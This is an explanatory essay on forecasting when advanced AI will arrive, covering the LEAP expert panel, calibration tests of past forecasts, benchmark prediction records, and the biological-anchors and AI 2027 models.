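The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to improve on occasional surveys by questioning the same people every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028. According to the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, its experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, so the institute can examine why they disagree.

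In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, using a demanding definition set out in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

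The panellists forecast when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system existed, not when it would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would happen before 2100. On that condition, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches such a verdict this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

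| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so the date should be about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058. This is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers, and the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date. But the unconditional median should be several years later than 2050, which matters when comparing surveys. For example, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the 2023 survey's 2047 next to LEAP's 2050, which it attributes to 205 experts. It correctly calls the second date conditional,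 but a reader who misses that word will think the two surveys nearly agree.

After the adjustment, the two dates are about ten years apart, and LEAP's is surprisingly the later one. LEAP's AGI needs no physical skills and can cost more than a human worker, so it should arrive before HLMI. The panel also answered two and a half years after the HLMI survey, following a great deal of progress. LEAP's date may be later because its definition refers to "every" occupation, as the FAOL question does, or because a majority of the panel might recognise AGI only years after it had arrived, or refuse to recognise it at all. The presence of economists and policy specialists is a less likely reason, because the institute found hardly any systematic differences between its groups of experts in the first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would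 produce.

The panel may also never vote. If LEAP ends in 2028 as planned, there will be no panel in 2050, and most of these forecasts will be about how a hypothetical panel would vote.

### The dispute over 23%

Asking people to forecast the panel's opinion had already caused a problem in LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The report originally put the average expert's chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 23%. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures. The launch post repeated the claim.

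The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked the experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, not a probability of rapid progress. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* compared it to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

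The forum writer Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far a panellist's answer could differ from the probability they believe. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, nearly 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, about 20% still will. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the panellist's best answer is the average of those two percentages weighted by their chances, or about 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

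On the same assumptions, a panellist who answered 23% after careful thought would be giving rapid progress only a 4 or 5% chance. Probably few people reasoned this way. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted answering as if the question had been about his own probability. Nobody can now tell how many others did the same, so the 23% can't be converted into a probability.

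The institute corrected the report and the post, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who works at the institute, defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and that a vote by the panel gives the institute something to score. He said the question also separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what that person expects better-informed colleagues to conclude, and that the report's five main findings each had other support. titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the report as a whole, but wanted the institute to ask people directly for their own probabilities and to add a second, scoreable question about the panel.

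That design seems better. The 2026 question on AGI partly follows it, since it asks for a probability. But that probability is about the panel's verdict, so someone who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2050, but doubts that the panel will admit it, should give an answer below 100%.

### Changes of mind and the range of opinion

LEAP is more informative about how opinion changes, because the same people can answer the same question more than once. Its panellists forecast AI's importance by 2040 in the first wave, in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.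 Changes in who took part can't explain this rise, as they might in most comparisons between earlier surveys.

Individual forecasts were less stable than the averages. Within nine months, 15% of participants had moved up by more than one level and 11% had moved down by more than one. A full level is a large step on this scale, so about a quarter of participants substantially revised their view, many of them in the opposite direction to the group. Some surely had good reasons, but this much movement also suggests that many people have no firm forecast and come up with a somewhat different one each time.

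Surveys can also show how widely experts disagree, which a single median date does not. Adamczewski combined the task and job questions from the AI Impacts data and found a median forecast of a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. As quoted in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. These numbers come from fitted curves, since nobody answered a question about either year. By these estimates, a quarter of the experts thought full automation by 2048 almost impossible, and another quarter thought it more likely than not.

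LEAP found a similar spread on a much more specific question. In 2025, it asked experts how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Vague definitions can't explain much of this disagreement.

The range depends on who is surveyed. LEAP's public group, weighted to match the US population, expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons, whereas Walsh's readers had expected HLMI decades sooner than his experts. At the early end, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, among participants in its forecasting survey for 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that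 expert surveys, too, may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. This worry is weaker for the AI Impacts surveys, because only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

LEAP's next two waves covered the risks and benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which describes the first of them, reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, but that is a different kind of event from AGI. The panel's AGI forecast therefore still dates from May 2026, before the advances that led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their timelines in November. If the institute asks the same panellists the same AGI question again, the change in their answers will be easier to interpret than the 2050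 date was.

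## Can the calibration of AI timelines be tested, and what do the tests show?

Surveys record what people believe about when human-level AI will arrive. We have to compare past forecasts with what happened to find out whether those beliefs are reliable. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

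Calibration alone is a low bar. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who gives 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. Her score is

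(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21.

A colleague who gives 80% on the three wet days and 10% on the seven dry ones scores 0.019. Someone who gives 50% every day scores 0.25 whatever the weather.

With few events, luck can decide the scores. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 US Senate races, and prices on the betting site Polymarket scored 0.101. Both figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call. A Republican win there would raise them to 0.108 and 0.130, so that one race could change each score by more than the 0.015 gap between them.

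Detecting small calibration errors takes many events. If things that a forecaster calls 30% likely happen 27% of the time, it takes roughly 900 independent events before the three-point gap is twice the typical sampling error. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, but some other subjects offer plenty of events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

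### Why waiting is a weak test

Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and forecaster B gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours B only slightly. B gave non-arrival a 95% chance and A gave it 70%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. A reader who had trusted both equally should then put 58% on B being the better guide. Arrival would be much stronger evidence, favouring A by 0.30/0.05, or 6 to 1, and the same reader should then put 86% on A.

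Even a long wait provides limited evidence against a forecast. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave his milestone a 50% chance by 2030 and a 76% chance by January 2037. If 2030 passes without it, a sceptic who had given it 10% gains an advantage of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If it still hasn't arrived by January 2037, eleven years after the forecast, a sceptic who had given it 20% by that date has an advantage of 0.8/0.24, or 3.3 to 1.

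One of the clearest disagreements on record will be just as hard to settle by waiting. In the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and AI experts 9%, although *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that only five AI experts answered. An affirmation would favor the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, but both groups thought it unlikely, and its absence would favor the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to 1.

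Splitting a timeline into more questions doesn't solve the problem, because one arrival date settles them all. A forecaster's probabilities for 2027, 2028 and 2029, for example, don't provide three independent tests of calibration.

Scoring long-range forecasts before their deadlines can make even perfectly calibrated ones look wrong. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and 15 have arrived by 2030. If we score only the settled questions, all 15 came true, and 50% looks much too low. If we count the other 85 as failures, only 15% came true, and 50% looks much too high. The fair method is to score the probability each forecaster gave for arrival by 2030, if they gave one.

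Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, have a similar problem. If someone predicts that AI will score 40% on a benchmark by December, a score of 60% in March proves the forecast too low, but nobody can prove it too high until December. A review written before the deadline will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates.

### The 2016 survey's narrow tasks

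Because the arrival of transformative AI is such a poor test of forecasts, researchers have checked predictions of smaller events. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers asked about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and some of the predicted dates were early enough to check. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the median answers with what AI could do in February 2023. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could implement it in less than a year. Levermore therefore treated anything AI had publicly done by February 2023 as feasible by February 2022, about five and a half years after the survey.

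He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.19, or 0.21 in an earlier version of the analysis. If every date had been 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times nearer, the score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27.

The table in the earlier version by Levermore also allows a rough check of calibration:

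| Chance of being feasible in time, rounded down | Tasks | Judged met |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 |

The bottom row looks worse than it is because rounding puts a task with a 45% chance in the same row as one with a 10% chance. Levermore thought his shortcuts had raised the Brier score by 5–10%.

These results are respectable, and Levermore concluded that sceptics should trust the researchers slightly more. But a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share Levermore judged met, would have scored 0.21. At 0.19, the survey's medians did only a little better than this forecaster, who would have known the overall pace of progress but nothing about the individual tasks. Levermore found more skill by comparing 0.19 with the 0.31 he got when he shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks. However, that was a single shuffle, and the average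 over all possible shuffles of the earlier table is about 0.27.

The test is also coarse. If all the dates had been nearer by a factor of 1.2, the score would have been 0.21 instead of 0.19. With 32 tasks and so much rounding, this difference could easily be due to chance, so the data hardly distinguish a forecast of ten years from one of eight.

Levermore listed other weaknesses. Labs may have met some milestones in private. He scored only the half of the survey that asked respondents to supply years for fixed probabilities, and the framing mattered for narrow tasks too. Respondents who supplied years gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, while those who supplied probabilities gave it 27.5%. He also acknowledged that his verdicts were somewhat subjective. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, for example, he ruled that AI could not yet earn high marks for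 a high-school essay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats forecasts for nearly the same task as a failure of foresight, because experts surveyed in mid-2022 had still expected it to take years.

### Ten years after the survey

By mid-2026 the 50% dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed. Nine tasks had at least a 90% chance of being feasible by then, four had somewhat more than 50%, fifteen had exactly 50%, and the last four had 10% or less, so roughly 19 should have been feasible if the medians were well calibrated. Nobody appears to have published a new scoring. On Levermore's reading of "feasible", labs would have until mid-2027 to demonstrate the tasks due in 2026.

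A few examples show how uneven the record is. The years come from adding the median answers to 2016:

| Task | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the game Angry Birds | 2018, 2020, 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2018, 2021–22, 2026 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2019, 2026, 2036 | Met by February 2023 |
| Win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2031, 2051, 2071 | Within reach by 2026 |
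| Generate and prove top theorems | 2026, 2066, 2106 | Proofs at this level in 2026 |

The two mathematics milestones are the most striking misses. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). In July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra (Roytburg, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, 2026). In September AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

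A strict judge could say that AI has still not met the theorem milestone, because the milestone includes thinking of the theorems as well as proving them, and people posed all four of these problems. But AI can now do the proving, about 40 years before the median date for the whole task. AI that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis can presumably also win the Putnam, a contest for students, 25 years ahead of the 2016 median.

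The researchers gave the theorem milestone a 10% chance by 2026, and a calibrated group should sometimes see its 10% events happen. The Putnam miss counts more heavily against them, because they put its 10% date in 2031. Only four of the 32 tasks had medians more than ten years away. These are the closest thing in the list to long-range forecasts, and AI has reached, or nearly reached, two of them decades early. So although Levermore found a decent score for the researchers' short-range dates, some of their distant ones were badly wrong.

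Later forecasters did no better on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, but only a 10% chance by 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035 as late as June 2026. That date isn't directly comparable, because the question required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which adds time.

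Even observers who followed the field closely did not foresee how soon a Millennium problem would be solved. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining ones as equally out of reach for AI and people, but the first of these was solved within weeks.

### Superforecasters and AI experts on benchmarks

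Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics, and they have found AI harder to predict. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. They greatly underestimated progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, forecasters' predictions were too low again in his follow-up for 2023, and experts' predictions were even lower.

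The XPT, which closed a month before ChatGPT came out, gave more detailed results. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes when the institute that ran it assessed short-range accuracy in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The AI outcomes surprised both groups:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
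| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios in the four rows would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which would be far stronger evidence than we would get from several years of waiting for AGI. But multiplying them assumes that the four outcomes were independent, and the same rapid progress in language models drove all of them. The Olympiad row alone favours the experts by about 4 to 1, and the combined ratio is probably much closer to that than to 65 to 1.

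The experts' lead disappeared when the institute counted the resolved questions on every subject. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. For example, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 or $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So the low AI forecasts weren't part of a general tendency to underestimate technology.

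Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. A forecaster of AI timelines therefore needs a good reason to depart from a trend, because the XPT participants' departures did not make their forecasts more accurate on average.

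The institute's monthly panel, LEAP, has made similar errors since. In a survey round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than forecast.

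The miss is smaller than it sounds. According to a note under the institute's post, the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solved. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three, and GPT-5.2 added two more. Some panellists had also expected rapid progress, since a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR measures it on software tasks. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute,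 METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed, so most of the growth expected over eight months had happened in three weeks.

### The 2025 survey by AI Digest

Not every group has underestimated AI benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 took part. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. They were fairly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030. About a third also gave 80% intervals:

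| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
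| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3%, and the share of intervals may refer to the older figure.)

Of all 906 intervals, 77% contained the true value, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. But there were only seven outcomes, and the intervals for each question tended to be right or wrong together. If the AI companies had earned $20 billion, many more people would have been right about revenue, and the group would have looked better calibrated with the same forecasts.

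The benchmark medians were still good. The FrontierMath median looks almost perfect, partly by luck, because it combines two opposite errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median among those who answered after it was about 10% too high.

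The revenue forecast was the furthest off, at only about half the actual figure. This was partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated. It included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, but many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

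Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related events are too few to show much. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how far language models could help non-experts with biology.

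### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

The writer Benjamin Todd thinks the calibration of AI timelines can be tested. In October 2026 he reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. His own forecasts were also too low. When he joined the forecasting panel LEAP in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total was $100 billion by July.

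Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks stuck near zero may be about to climb quickly.

Todd's review is informative but isn't a neutral sample, because he published it two months before the end-of-2026 deadlines, when forecasts could already have proved too low but not too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by December might still turn out too high. The timing can't explain the largest misses, since the actual FrontierMath score of 94% is already far above the forecast of 32%, but it does make the claim about "almost everyone" less certain. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself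 included, were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The underestimates were of AI capabilities and AI companies' revenue.

Some prominent forecasts erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By July 2026, a preliminary update put the figure at about 75%. Some shortfall was to be expected, because *AI 2027* followed its authors' modal timeline and their median date was later. Yet the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

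AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports worse results for bold claims. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one came true, the prediction of a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Because the site selects prominent predictions and had settled only five, its 20% success rate isn't an estimate of how often AI forecasts come true. But the results do suggest that Todd's praise for company leaders depends on which of their statements one counts. His rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months, so even by his account the wait can be three times as long as promised.

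The best-supported pattern is narrower than Todd's title suggests. Since 2021, forecasters who did not expect very fast progress have repeatedly set benchmark forecasts too low. Those who did expect it were about right on benchmarks in 2025, while the most aggressive published scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. All three underestimated revenue.

### From benchmarks to dates for transformative AI

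If people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast HLMI well, we could adopt the dates of the best scorers. The most direct evidence, from the 2025 survey, is discouraging. On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had +0.059. This difference is tiny given that individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and Epoch AI found that it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

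The AI Futures Project remarked that the world would "naively" seem on track for HLMI in 2030, since these forecasters had a median HLMI date of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks. The word "naively" is needed because people with later dates had been just as accurate, so the same reasoning would put the world on track for their dates too.

Epoch AI suggests that the scores fail to separate the two groups because a person can expect HLMI late for either of two reasons: they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or they think benchmarks measure little of what HLMI requires. Respondents with early HLMI dates did tend to make higher benchmark forecasts. But the second reason is central to the disagreement between Lifland, whose median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks would not show which of them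 is right about how far AI still is from HLMI.

In a similar comparison from the XPT, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various global disasters were by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-range accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-range judgements to trust. The comparison tested risk estimates rather than AI dates, and most of the 38 questions were unrelated to AI.

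Track records are still useful. A forecaster who gave a late date because they expected slow benchmark progress should move it earlier when progress is faster than expected. The superforecasters in the XPT are a good example. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, against the experts' 2046, and their 90% interval began in 2035. To count as advanced, the AI had to pass a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old video game quickly. Several of these tasks are close to the skills on which the superforecasters had been too pessimistic. How many years they should subtract is a matter of judgement, because no test has yet linked an error in forecasting MATH or FrontierMath scores to an error in years on a date like 2060.

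Short-range questions about the use of AI would test the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil better than more benchmark questions would. Lifland's view would gain support if revenue and the share of work done by AI rose along with benchmark scores, and Erdil's would if scores kept rising without AI doing much more of the economy's work. Forecasters did worst on this kind of question in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks one reason is that they had less good data to extrapolate from.

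## What does a quantitative model add to a forecaster's judgement?

Some forecasters build a quantitative model instead of naming a date directly. They estimate the quantities that the date depends on, such as the price of computing power, and calculate the date from them. A model can combine several trends that nobody could combine reliably in their head, and other people can check the working. But many of the inputs are guesses, and readers who see equations and simulations may mistake the result for a measurement.

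### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the most influential early model in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, which probably held most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, she asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. She measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI at the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP.

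For the first part, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. There are several ways to count this, so she used six estimates, or anchors, and gave each a weight. A summary by Epoch AI gives these figures:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
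| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power that needs up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, and as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10^37 | 20% |
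| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

(A "lesson" here is the experience an AI needs to tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The other 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.)

For the second part, Cotra extended three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together these implied a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050 to suggest less precision.

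In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of it had held up. AI had improved mainly through more computation, as Cotra expected, and her forecasts of spending and prices were close. Her large error was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they had become about three times as efficient. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast.

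In a simplified calculation, changing the assumed growth rate moves the date by ten years. Alexander puts the gap to be closed at a factor of about 10^12. At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold growth about 12 years, so counting from 2020 the dates are 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042, partly because some of her trends level off. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published an updated version of her model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

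The anchors mattered less, although they look like the weakest part of the model. Going from the medium-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one multiplies the computation needed by more than 300, but at 10.7-fold annual growth this adds only two and a half years. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the result.

Cotra had based her figure for algorithmic progress mostly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI, so she lengthened the halving time. Without that adjustment, her figure would have been about 1.7-fold a year, still far short of threefold. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent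 less time on this input than on any other main input.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report but still found it useful. His Cold Takes article *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argued that the report's purpose was to set limits on the date. This is a sensible use of such a rough model, but the early limit now looks wrong too, since the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had identified a likely cause. The model used single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency where it should have used ranges, so its final curve was too narrow.

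Transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander could compare Cotra's date of 2052 only with newer forecasts, and nobody yet knows whether it is wrong. But the growth rates in her model can be checked against data. Crox could replace them and see how far the date moved, which would have been impossible if Cotra had published only her overall impression that AI would arrive around 2050.

### The *AI 2027* model

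*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) supports its scenario with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as an AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, built two versions. The simpler one extended METR's measurements of time horizons, starting from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then judged how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland chose 10 years to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. The model calculated when AI would reach that time horizon, added a few months for the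 AI to become cheap, and shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research. Repeating this many times with inputs drawn from ranges gave a spread of dates.

The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the curve. They gave about 40% to steady doubling and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings on the second curve take

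T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

However large n gets, the total stays below T / 0.1, or ten times the first doubling. With a first doubling of 6 months, every further doubling, without end, fits into five years:

| Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 months | 34 months |
| 12 | 72 months | 43 months |
| 20 | 120 months | 53 months |
| Any number | No limit | Under 60 months |

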